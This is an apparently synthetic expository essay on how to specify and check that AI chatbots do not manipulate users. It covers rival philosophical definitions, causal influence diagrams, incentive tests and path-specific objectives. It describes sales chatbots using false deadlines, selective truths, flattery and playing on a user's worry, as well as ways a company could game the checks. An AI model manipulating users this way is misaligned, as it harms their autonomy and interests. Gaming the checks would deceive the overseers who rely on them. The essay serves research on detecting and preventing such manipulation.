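# Specifying and checking that an AI system does not manipulate its users

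## What a specification against manipulation has to state

Conversational AI systems influence what their users believe, want and buy, and some of that influence is manipulation. A specification against manipulation is an attempt to rule it out, in words or symbols precise enough that someone could prove, test or refute the claim that a given system complies. The concept of manipulation comes from moral philosophy, and the standard of precision comes from software engineering. Combining them is difficult because philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, and engineers need one before they start.

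Suppose a phone company's chatbot helps people choose between two plans, A and B, and the company earns more on B. Plan B is chosen by 30% of people who decide unaided and 50% of those who talk to the chatbot first. What would have to be true for this to be manipulation?

Several explanations could fit the figures of 30% and 50%. B may suit many customers better, but the price table hides this, so they change their minds once the chatbot has asked about their data use and done the calculation. The chatbot may falsely write that the offer on B ends tonight. Or everything it writes may be true, but it mentions the billing complaints about A and leaves out the ones about B. These explanations differ in how the change came about and whom it serves, which the figures don't measure.

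The example is close to current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI chats or to run AI sales agents on their websites. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a real catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. On a search page that ranked the sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot instructed to push those titles, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of them reported noticing any bias. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were on average no better for anyone, so the innocent explanation of the phone-plan figures (B really is the better plan) mostly doesn't apply here. But the participants showed little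 sign of having been harmed. They kept their book over a dollar in cash about as often as people in the other groups, and most of those who kept it still did so after the researchers had told them everything.

### Influence and its kinds

Influence is any difference a system makes to a person's beliefs, preferences, emotions or choices, whether good or bad. Manipulation is the objectionable kind of influence, and philosophers disagree over whether it is objectionable because it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them.

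The neighbouring terms have more settled meanings. Rational persuasion moves people with relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves them room to weigh both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" alone more broadly, for any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. Deception means deliberately causing a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Coercion changes people's options rather than their thinking, and leaves them only one acceptable choice, as the phone company would if it threatened to disconnect everyone who stayed on A. A nudge changes how the options are presented without removing any of them or changing their price. Listing B first and ticking its box in advance are both nudges.

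Manipulation is hard to distinguish from deception and from nudging. Researchers commonly treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so a chatbot can manipulate users while telling only the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a friend off a plane by talking about recent crashes, all of them real. With nudging, the difficulty is that some influence is unavoidable. Any list of plans has to put one first, and defenders of nudging take this as a reason not to call a deliberate ordering manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that the inevitability of some influence does not excuse every use of it, just as unavoidable jostling on a packed subway car does not excuse a passenger who uses it to shove a rival for a job out of the closing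 doors. There is still no consensus on which nudges are manipulative.

Manipulation is usually supposed to damage autonomy, which means self-government. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the usual conditions for autonomy into competency (roughly, being able to think rationally and control oneself) and authenticity (acting on desires that are in some sense one's own). Autonomy differs from freedom, since a customer who can sign up for either phone plan is free, but her autonomy depends on where her wish for plan B came from. Autonomy can describe a whole life or a single decision, and for a phone plan the single decision matters.

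Defining manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy risks circularity, because accounts of autonomy normally include independence from manipulation. A circular definition gives a tester nothing to look for, so the specification has to define at least one of the two without relying on the other.

### Five blanks

A formal specification is a mathematical description of what a program must do, written in a language with fixed grammar and meaning so that engineers can reason from it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, considers trying to formally specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a wide range of facts about the world, and people disagree about the edge cases of "harm". The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require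 extracting beliefs from a neural network. A rule against manipulation has the same difficulties, and many of the facts it depends on concern users' mental states.

Before anyone can check such a rule, its author has to fill in five blanks.

1. Which system? The bare language model is one candidate. The model together with the company's instructions and the page layout is another. In the e-book experiment, chatbots built on the same five models led 26.8% of people to a sponsored title when they showed those titles first but described them neutrally, against 61.2% under instructions to persuade. A certificate for the bare model would not have covered much.

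2. Which human variable? The choice of plan is easy to record. But a chatbot could leave the choice alone and change what a customer believes about her data use, or how anxious she feels about running out, and each of those needs its own measurement.

3. Compared with which baseline? Against no assistant at all, the phone chatbot has an effect of 20 percentage points. If a leaflet with the same facts would bring 45% of customers to B, the effect against the leaflet is 5 points. Comparing people with their own earlier selves does not work well, as Carroll and colleagues note, because people change without any manipulation and often for the better.

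4. Which relation between system and variable is forbidden? "No influence" is the simplest answer, and it would outlaw software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. Narrower answers diverge. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, looks instead at whether the steering mainly serves the designer's objectives or the user's own reflective interests. Salvi and colleagues happen to have run a case that splits these definitions: they warned one group about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, and 55.5% of that group chose one anyway. With the objective in plain view, a test for hidden objectives passes the chatbot. A test for whose interests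 it serves probably fails it.

5. With what tolerance, over which people? No experiment can establish an effect of exactly zero, so the author must choose a number. An average also conceals a lot. Twenty points could mean that every customer became somewhat more likely to take B. It could also mean that a quarter of customers, none of whom would have taken B unaided, now take it four times out of five, while the chatbot has no effect on the rest.

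A crude way to fill in the blanks for the phone company might be to require that the deployed chatbot, with its current instructions, not raise the share of customers choosing B by more than 5 percentage points over a leaflet with the same facts, in any age group. A tester could check this, but it doesn't quite match what people mean by manipulation. An honest chatbot that explains things much better than the leaflet would fail, while one that lies to every customer would pass if it raised the share choosing B by only 4 percentage points.

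Engineers separate specification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "specification" for defining the desired behaviour and "validation" for making sure the definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. The phone company's rule is a tolerable specification with poor validation. Training a system to follow the rule could make matters worse, because a proxy that tracks the real concern in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the proxy.

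### Policies, interventions and counterfactuals

The phone company's rule contains the word "raise", which is causal, so a formal version needs a notation for causes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's structural causal model. It has a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and a background term for everything the model leaves out, and a probability distribution over the background terms. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. For the phone company, the message D affects the customer's belief O about how much data she needs, O affects her choice Y, and D may also affect Y directly. Adding the company's revenue as a quantity to maximize makes this a causal influence diagram, the usual tool for studying a system's incentives. The function that determines D is the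 policy, the rule by which the chatbot picks its messages from what it has observed, possibly with some randomness.

An intervention, written do(D = d), deletes the function for D, fixes D at the value d and leaves every other function as it was. This is different from looking at the people who happened to receive d. Customers who open a chat window may already be leaning towards B, and then part of the 50% reflects who they are. If chance decided who talked to the chatbot, the figures do give the causal effect:

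P(Y = B | do(chatbot)) − P(Y = B | do(no assistant)) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

A counterfactual concerns one particular person, with her background terms held fixed, such as whether a customer who chose B after chatting would have chosen A without the chat. Percentages alone don't determine this. If 30 of every 100 customers choose B without the chat and 50 choose B with it, the chatbot may have moved 20 from A to B and nobody the other way. Or it may have moved 50 from A to B and 30 from B to A, changing 80 choices instead of 20. A randomized comparison of two groups would show the same percentages in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the functions, or assumptions about them.

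Counterfactuals can also be nested. Everitt and colleagues define, in effect, the choice a customer would make if she saw the plain leaflet but held the beliefs the chatbot would have given her. Comparing that with her choice under the leaflet alone isolates the influence the chatbot has by changing her beliefs from other influences, such as a box ticked in advance.

The standard tool for modeling conversations with many turns is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function. The usual goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's cognitive state θ, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates what happens.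 The system's actions can change θ, and the reward function depends on it, so the same contract for plan B may count as a bad outcome by the customer's original standards and a good one by the standards she has after a week of messages. The paper also shows that influence that looks sinister can look desirable when the same mathematics is described differently. Even with this formalism, somebody still has to fill in the fourth blank by deciding which influence to forbid.

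### Three ways of checking

One way to check a specification is to prove that the system satisfies it. In the scheme of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a verifier proves this relative to a world model, which describes what the system's outputs lead to. Without a world model, a verifier can check only properties of inputs and outputs, such as "never writes that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't". To check a property of outcomes such as "never leaves a customer with a false belief about her data use", the verifier needs a world model that includes people, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An error rate of 1% per message over a 20-message chat gives about 82%, and justifying the 1% would require evidence about customers.

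According to the same proposal, a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both interpretable and highly accurate. It suggests including a set of possible reactions for each person in the model and proving the property for all of them. This is cautious, but a set wide enough to be safe may well include a customer who believes anything, and it is hard to see how a useful chatbot could satisfy the property for that customer.

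Another way to check a chatbot is to test its outputs by running it through many conversations and counting how often it uses manipulative tactics such as guilt trips and false deadlines. This rate is the system's propensity to manipulate. Such testing finds failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

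The remaining way is to measure effects on people, by assigning some of them to the chatbot and others to the baseline and comparing what they then believe or do. The size of the difference is the system's efficacy. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a chatbot's outputs did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. They tested one model and analysed its outputs only in conversations about public policy, but the result is enough to make a low cue count a doubtful substitute for a study of effects. A study of effects can't replace an examination of outputs either, because good arguments can shift beliefs as well as bad ones. For this reason, they call their measure "persuasive" and not "manipulative" efficacy.

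### A property of the pair

Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as dyadic, meaning that its success depends on both the system and the person. Suppose the phone chatbot truthfully writes that plan B never slows down, however much data a customer uses. This gives a customer who streams films on the train every day information she needs. Another customer uses almost no data, but has mentioned that he lies awake worrying about losing touch with his daughter. The same sentence plays on that worry and sells him a plan he doesn't need. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which offers a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, lists a user's vulnerability among the conditions that can make an otherwise acceptable nudge impermissible. It also lists power asymmetry and how easily the user can reverse the step, which is easier with a plan he can cancel next week than with a two-year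 contract.

Some faults do not depend on who reads the text. A tester can catch a false deadline, for example, by comparing the chatbot's messages with the company's price list. But exploiting a weakness requires a customer who has that weakness, so no list of banned sentences will cover it. The specification has to cover how the policy behaves with each kind of customer, and a test that uses one standard customer checks only one combination of policy and customer.

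A system can also lose the property without any change to its software. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons between participants in India and participants in Britain or the United States. A phone company that has checked its chatbot on British customers would have to check it again on Indian customers if it launched the chatbot in India.

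## Choosing a definition: where rival accounts of manipulation disagree

To fill in the fourth blank, the relation between system and user that the rule forbids, an author has to choose one account of manipulation. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on manipulation in 2025. Noggle offers a definition, while Cohen denies that there can be one. *Manipulation* (2026), by De Marco and Davies, announces two special issues of the Journal of Practical Ethics on the subject. In one, Noggle and Cohen answer each other, and in the other, four more philosophers comment.

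### The philosophical accounts

On one old account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Read literally, this covers influence that produces behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly anything a chatbot writes would qualify, since even a customer who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about what to do. A looser reading covers any influence that works by something other than reasons, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. One could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but deciding which ones is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

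Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that manipulation is trickery. On his account, there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and a manipulator tries to lead another person away from those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. So a phone company's chatbot that mentions only the billing complaints about plan A manipulates its customers, even though every sentence it writes is true.

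Philosophers who define manipulation as trickery disagree about whose ideals determine whether a mental state is faulty. If the influencer's ideals do, the chatbot manipulates only when it tries to induce a state that it regards as faulty, so a tester has to find out what a neural network regards as faulty. If the ideals are objective, the tester needs an agreed standard for, say, how worried a customer should be about running out of data.

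Trickery accounts don't obviously cover nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail, which can work on someone who sees the situation accurately. Pressure accounts do. On these accounts, a manipulator penalizes refusal, but not severely enough to amount to coercion. In an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug, so the patient agrees for the sake of the relationship. Most defenders of pressure accounts say only that pressure is enough for manipulation, and accept that there are other kinds.

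The word "manipulation" then covers two rather different things, and Noggle's 2025 book tries to unite them. He argues that pressure works only when the target acts against her own better judgement, and that acting this way is a mistake, just as a false belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this argument will convince people. A tester who adopted his account would need to know what the customer thought best at the moment she gave in.

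Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Such influence typically exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. This definition suits software, since users seldom know what a system has learned about them or why it ranked one option above another.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. In one case, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels her trip out of guilt. The father need not hide anything. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman's ploy stops being manipulation when the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman's behavior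 is no different. A specification that counted only hidden influence as manipulation would let a phone company make a failing chatbot pass by teaching customers to recognize its tactics, without changing the chatbot.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there are for doing so. Even if the customer has excellent reasons to take plan B, an influencer who doesn't care about showing them to her is manipulating her. The account is morally neutral. Klenk accepts that parents who steer small children are often manipulating them, and suspects that this is often permissible. A chatbot trained purely to make sales would almost automatically count as manipulative, because nothing in its training signal depends on whether customers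 see the reasons.

### Definitions written for AI

Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoided choosing between several of these accounts by joining them with "or". On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and then responds in a way that benefits the agent, for any of these reasons:

- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
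- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

They don't require intent. "Benefit" here means that the person's response serves the objective the agent was built to pursue. The clause separates manipulation that the objective encourages from manipulation that happens by error. Carroll and colleagues object that the objective alone won't always reveal the difference. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating internet text, in which case the problem lies in the training data.

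In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ. They find difficulties with each and don't settle on a definition.

- **Incentives**: does changing people raise the system's reward in training? A system may have such an incentive and never act on it. A randomly initialized network has learned nothing from incentives, but could still, by an extraordinary fluke, behave very manipulatively.
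- **Intent**: can one understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective? Nobody has an agreed way to measure this. But without it, a single bad action that a system tried at random while exploring would count as manipulation.
- **Covertness**: how far is the person unaware of the way the system is trying to change them? Users may be ignorant of how it decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance matters.
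- **Harm**: is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? Answering this takes a value judgement about which changes in people's beliefs and preferences are bad.

The four axes allow fifteen possible definitions (2⁴ − 1), even before anyone sets a threshold for covertness. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, chose incentives, intent and covertness when they proposed wording for the European Union's AI law. They conceded that covertness is only a proxy, because guilt trips work without being hidden. Carroll and colleagues are more inclined to require covertness. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. By that reasoning, the father in Klenk's example may have coerced his daughter, though "coerced" seems a strong word for remarks she could have shrugged off.

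### Seven cases

The definitions conflict on ordinary cases. In each case below, an AI system is responsible for the influence, everything it says about the options is true, and its training rewards it when people respond as intended.

- An organ donor form registers everyone who doesn't untick a box, and most people never think about the box.
- The same form adds a line saying that the box starts out ticked because most people leave it as they find it.
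- A stop-smoking service shows smokers a picture of a diseased lung. They already know the facts, and the service chose the picture to bring the danger home to them.
- The phone chatbot calls a customer's routine questions brilliant, then recommends plan B.
- A clock counts down the hours left on a discount that really does end at midnight.
- A storytelling app makes a reader cry over a character she knows is invented.
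- The phone chatbot lists plan B first, although it is no better for the customer, because people tend to pick whatever comes first.

Except for the smoking picture, the system uses each method purely because it works. In the table, "Yes" means the influence is manipulation under that definition, and "bypasses reason" is used in its looser sense.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Faulty mental state | Pressure | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Kenton and colleagues |
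|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out donor default | Yes: inertia decides | No: nobody believes anything false | No: unticking is free | Yes: few notice its effect | Yes: used because it works | Yes: bypasses reason |
| Disclosed default | Yes: inertia still decides | No: people know more than before | No: unticking is free | No: the form explains it | Yes: the tick still gives no reasons | Yes: bypasses reason |
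| Smoking picture | Yes: fear without new facts | No: the fear fits the danger | No: the cost comes from smoking | No: its purpose is obvious | No: meant to make a reason vivid | Yes: bypasses reason |
| Flattery | Yes: praise is no reason to buy | Yes: an inflated self-image | No: refusing costs nothing | No: easy to see through | Yes: used because it works | Yes: faulty mental state |
| True countdown | No: a deadline is a reason | No: the urgency fits the deadline | Yes: waiting costs the discount | No: the clock is on display | Yes: used to speed up sales | Yes: pressure |
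| Moving story | Yes: feeling without argument | No: the sadness fits the story | No: she can stop reading | No: she knows what stories do | Yes: picked for the tears | Yes: bypasses reason |
| Plan B listed first | Yes: position is no reason | Yes: misplaced attention | No: A is one line down | Yes: few notice its effect | Yes: used because it works | Yes: faulty mental state |

The accounts disagree in every row, and some of the entries are debatable. Flattery would count as hidden influence if the customer never suspects that the praise has a purpose. The countdown is pressure only if losing the discount is a cost, which depends on whether the baseline is the full price or the reduced one. A company could argue that the discount was a gift offered for a limited time. Franklin and colleagues' definition would mostly match the hidden-influence column, because the system has the incentive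 and the intent in every case.

For careless influence, the entry on the smoking picture depends on why the service chose it. If the service had used the same picture only because it scored best in a trial, the entry would be "Yes", and nobody could tell this from the picture alone.

Kenton and colleagues' definition has "Yes" in all seven rows, and they expected some of this. They say it includes images of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on emotions and even jokes that briefly mislead the listener, and they call this breadth a notable downside. But they argue that someone with a safety mindset would rather know about all of these behaviours, including the beneficial ones. They add that the definition might exclude some entertainment if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

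### What a proof would prove

Suppose an open version of the phone chatbot lists plan B first and tells customers that it does so because the company earns more on B, while a quiet version lists whichever plan is cheaper for each customer first, without saying so. The open version passes a specification against hidden influence, and the quiet one fails it. The results are reversed under a specification against faulty mental states, because the open version draws attention to a plan for a reason unrelated to the customer's needs, while the quiet version draws attention to something that matters. Neither definition is stricter than the other, so a cautious author can't simply choose the stricter one.

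Let D(π, u) mean that policy π manipulates user u according to definition D. A proof can establish that D(π, u) is false for every user in some population, but not the unqualified claim that π is non-manipulative, because that claim doesn't specify a definition.

One might conclude that manipulation can't be formalized, because a proof needs a single definition and philosophers agree on none. Whichever definition a certificate uses, many competent people would deny that the certified property is the absence of manipulation. Some philosophers think further research can't fix this because there is no exact definition to find. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the features usually listed is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. In his 2025 book, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.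 If he is right, every precise D will misclassify some borderline cases.

This argument defeats the unqualified claim but not a claim that states its definition, which can still be useful. Barnhill has argued that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than isolating the feature of an influence that worries people and then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. For example, a phone company could promise never to rank plans by how much revenue they bring in, and a customer could care about that promise without any view on what manipulation is.

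Naming the definition also helps keep people from arguing past each other because they disagree about the word without realizing it, a danger Cohen (2023) describes in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* But readers tend to drop qualifications, so "free of hidden influence, as defined in the appendix" easily becomes "not manipulative" in an advertisement.

### Ways to settle on a definition

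A cautious author might require the system to pass under every definition. All seven cases in the table would then fail, including the smoking picture, and so would a history tutor that reads pupils a soldier's last letter home. For some tasks, no system could comply. For example, a chatbot has to list one plan first. Choosing the order by coin toss would still fail under the definition by Kenton and colleagues, because B would be listed first half the time, some customers would choose it for that reason, and a chatbot trained on revenue would benefit.

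The rule is easier to defend as a way to flag outputs for review than as a ban. Flagging is closer to what Kenton and colleagues had in mind, since they wanted to know about manipulation so that people could mitigate it where appropriate. But a rule that flags every list a chatbot makes filters out little, and reviewers would still need a narrower definition to decide which flags matter.

Requiring a system to pass under only one definition is far too lax. A chatbot that lied about plan A's coverage would pass under the pressure definition, because lying puts nobody under pressure. The requirement would still be too lax without that definition, which may seem unfair to count because few of its defenders offer it as complete. A chatbot that openly made customers feel guilty for preferring plan A would pass under the hidden-influence definition.

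A majority vote among the five philosophical accounts counts the undisclosed default, the flattery and the favourable ordering as manipulation and clears the other four cases, which is probably close to what many people would say. But the result depends on which accounts get a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats hidden influence as a version of bypassing reason. If those two accounts share one vote, and the looser sense of bypassing is kept, the undisclosed default goes from three votes out of five to a two-two tie.

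Most people who have to test for or regulate manipulation stipulate a definition for their own domain. Akbulut and colleagues defined it for their experiments as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason. They drew on Noggle, Susser and colleagues, and Klenk, even though these accounts conflict in the table, because a working definition only has to pick out something worth measuring. Akbulut and colleagues also treat manipulation as a harm in itself, even when nobody ends up worse off, whereas the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of significant harm.

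In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right, as long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. He begins the book with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could change the emotions they displayed. A regulator could forbid secret experiments on users' moods without deciding whether flattery is manipulation.

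A developer that stipulates its own definition may choose one its product already passes. If the phone company defined manipulation as hidden influence, it could keep its sales pitch and add a notice, and the e-book experiment suggests that the pitch would still work. An outside body can reduce this problem by setting the definition before anyone tests the system, and by publishing how the definition classifies a list of cases like the seven above, so that everyone can see what it allows.

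A single conversation can also span more than one domain. A chatbot could tell a moving story about a traveller stranded without data and then recommend a bigger data plan. The specification would need a rule for which definition applies, perhaps that the sales definition covers the whole conversation once a purchase comes up.

The remaining option is to ask the public. Researchers could show people many conversations, ask which are manipulative, and choose the definition that best fits the answers. This would tie the specification to the word as users and courts understand it. However, Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether a mental state must be faulty by the influencer's standards or by objective ones. People also commonly use "manipulation" to express disapproval, so a survey would partly measure whether they like the result. For example, someone who favours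 organ donation may excuse a pre-ticked box that an opponent condemns. Researchers could check for this by showing people the same pre-ticked box on a donor form and on an order form for plan B.

They would also have to decide what the judges see. Few people in the e-book experiment reported noticing the bias, so judges who read only the conversations might miss much that they would condemn if they had also read the chatbot's instructions. And a survey produces percentages, which suits Cohen's view that manipulation comes in degrees, but someone still has to choose the cut-off. A survey works better as evidence for a stipulated definition than as a replacement for one. An author could use it to reject definitions that most judges find absurd, such as any that condemns the smoking picture. If the judges split evenly on flattery, the author would still have to decide whether it counts as manipulation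 and state that decision in the specification.

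## Specifying no incentive to influence the user

An author who can't settle the dispute over definitions can try to avoid it by specifying what training rewards instead of what the system may write. If a phone company's chatbot gets no reward for changing how customers think, training gives it no incentive to get good at doing so. This approach covers only one of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues describe, but it has an exact definition and a test that can be done by hand in a few minutes.

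### A diagram for the phone chatbot

The test starts from the phone company's causal influence diagram, in which the chatbot's message, D, affects the customer's choice of plan, Y, both directly and through her belief, O, about how much data she needs. By convention, decisions such as D are squares, other variables are circles, and utility, the quantity that training maximizes, is a diamond. Here the utility, U, is the extra revenue from plan B, so an arrow runs from Y to U. The circle H is the customer's past data use. It has an arrow to D, because the chatbot has her past use on file when it writes the message, and another to O, because she has some idea of her own habits.

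The arrows can't form a loop, and no arrow can leave U. Everitt and colleagues work with diagrams that have a single decision, D. D can stand for the choice of a whole policy, so one decision can cover an entire chat, even one with 20 messages.

An instrumental control incentive on O exists if changing O is a way for an optimal chatbot to gain revenue. Everitt and colleagues define this with a nested counterfactual, in which the customer receives the message that an optimal policy π* sends but holds the belief she would have had after some other message d. Write U with the subscript O_d for the revenue that results. For a customer with history h, there is an incentive on O if, under every optimal policy, some d makes a difference on average:

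E_π\*[U_{O_d} | h] ≠ E_π\*[U | h]

Suppose the chatbot can send either an accurate estimate of the customer's data use or an inflated one, and B brings in an extra $10. She takes B 30% of the time if her belief is accurate and 50% of the time if it is inflated, and the message affects her choice only through her belief. The optimal policy sends the inflated estimate and earns an extra $5 on average. If she read the same message but kept the accurate belief, the company would earn an extra $3 on average. Because these amounts differ, there is an incentive to influence her belief.

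Everitt and colleagues proved that one can tell without any of these numbers whether such an incentive is possible. A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to utility. The path D → O → Y → U runs through her belief, so the diagram admits an incentive on it. It admits none on her past data use, because no message can change that. Suppose the author adds her mood after the chat, with an arrow from D but none leading on to U. The chatbot might well spoil her mood, but only as a side effect, which doesn't count as an incentive.

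### What a pass guarantees

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits its arrows produces that incentive. When a path exists, one can always construct such a model by making each variable on the path copy the one before it. But the message might hardly change real customers' beliefs. The criterion also does not measure an incentive's strength, so a path worth a cent a year fails the test just like one worth $5 a chat.

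The conclusion is much stronger when there is no path. Then either the message can't change X or X can't change the revenue. Swapping one value of X for another that a message could have produced therefore leaves U unchanged for every customer, whatever the functions are. This makes the criterion attractive for a specification, because a verifier can rule out an incentive without knowing how, or how strongly, messages change beliefs, and so without a validated model of human cognition.

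But the verifier does need the right graph. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for a causal diagram: a standard template, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure. Whatever its source, the diagram encodes assumptions, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that these lie in the missing arrows. Leaving out D → O means assuming that no message ever changes any customer's belief, while including it assumes very little because the effect could still be zero.

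Everitt and colleagues note that many causal relationships follow from how engineers design the system, which makes some omissions from the diagram easy to defend. The phone company wrote the formula for U and can show that it doesn't include a customer's mood. But if U is revenue over a whole year, a customer who leaves the chat annoyed may cancel her contract later that year. Her mood would then affect U through the cancellation, and a diagram that omits this path would be wrong.

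Leaving out a variable is riskier still, because the criterion can't detect an incentive to influence something that isn't in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A diagram drawn from those records would contain only clicks, recommendations and rewards, so it would show no incentive to influence anyone's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's hidden interests, which lies on a path from recommendation to reward.

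It is also unclear how finely a diagram should divide up a person. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone's preferences and beliefs are hard to separate, and that the right nodes and arrows for a given training setup may be ambiguous. A phone company that wanted to pass the check could draw D → Y → U, leave out beliefs, and truthfully report that its diagram shows no incentive to change them.

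### The honest adviser fails too

Suppose a consumer charity runs a rival chatbot, and its training gives one point whenever a customer picks the plan she would have picked had she known all the facts. For a customer who is better off with A, the accurate estimate scores 0.7 points on average and the inflated one scores 0.5, so the optimal policy sends the accurate estimate. But if she read the accurate estimate but formed the belief that the inflated estimate produces, the average score would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. So the honest chatbot also has an instrumental control incentive on her belief, along the same path as the sales chatbot, D → O → Y → U.

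The theorem is correct here, because explaining something to people changes their beliefs, and an adviser whose reward depends on good decisions gains by explaining well. The criterion shows that changing a variable is useful, but not which changes are useful, and telling explanation from manipulation requires knowing which. Conversely, a chatbot whose reward ignores customers passes easily, but nothing in its training makes it helpful, and it may still have learned manipulative habits from internet text.

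"No incentive to influence the user" is too broad a specification, much as "no influence" is. Kasirzadeh and Evans call some of a recommender's incentives desirable, such as the incentive to reach a state in which the user has liked the recent recommendations. Whoever writes the specification has to go through the diagram and decide, variable by variable, which incentives to remove.

### Cutting a path

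*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a way to decide which parts of the world a system should have no incentive to influence, and a way to remove that incentive. It calls a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily damaged by deliberate action). A customer's belief about her data use isn't very subtle, because it is right or wrong and the company could reward accuracy. Her worry about running out of data is a better candidate for a delicate variable, because nobody can specify how worried she ought to be. We can call this worry Z and add the arrows D → Z and Z → Y to the diagram.

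Penalizing changes in Z would require the author to decide which changes are harmful, since some are not. A path-specific objective leaves the chatbot free to change Z but doesn't reward it for doing so. The author chooses a default action, such as sending the text of the leaflet, and estimates the course the customer's worry would have taken after it, which Farquhar and colleagues call the natural distribution of the delicate state. Training then scores each message by the revenue it would bring if her worry had followed that course while everything else responded to the message. If d is the message and d₀ is the default, the score is U with D set to d and Z set to the value it would have had under d₀.

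Suppose a customer takes B 30% of the time after the leaflet. A clear breakdown of her data use raises this to 40%, purely by informing her. A message about missing a call from her daughter raises it to 50%, purely by worrying her. Ordinary training favors the worrying message because it earns $5, compared with $4 for the breakdown. The path-specific objective favors the breakdown. It still scores the breakdown at $4, but it scores the worrying message at only $3 because it calculates the score as if she were no more worried than after the leaflet. The chatbot can therefore still raise its score by persuading her with information, but not by frightening her.

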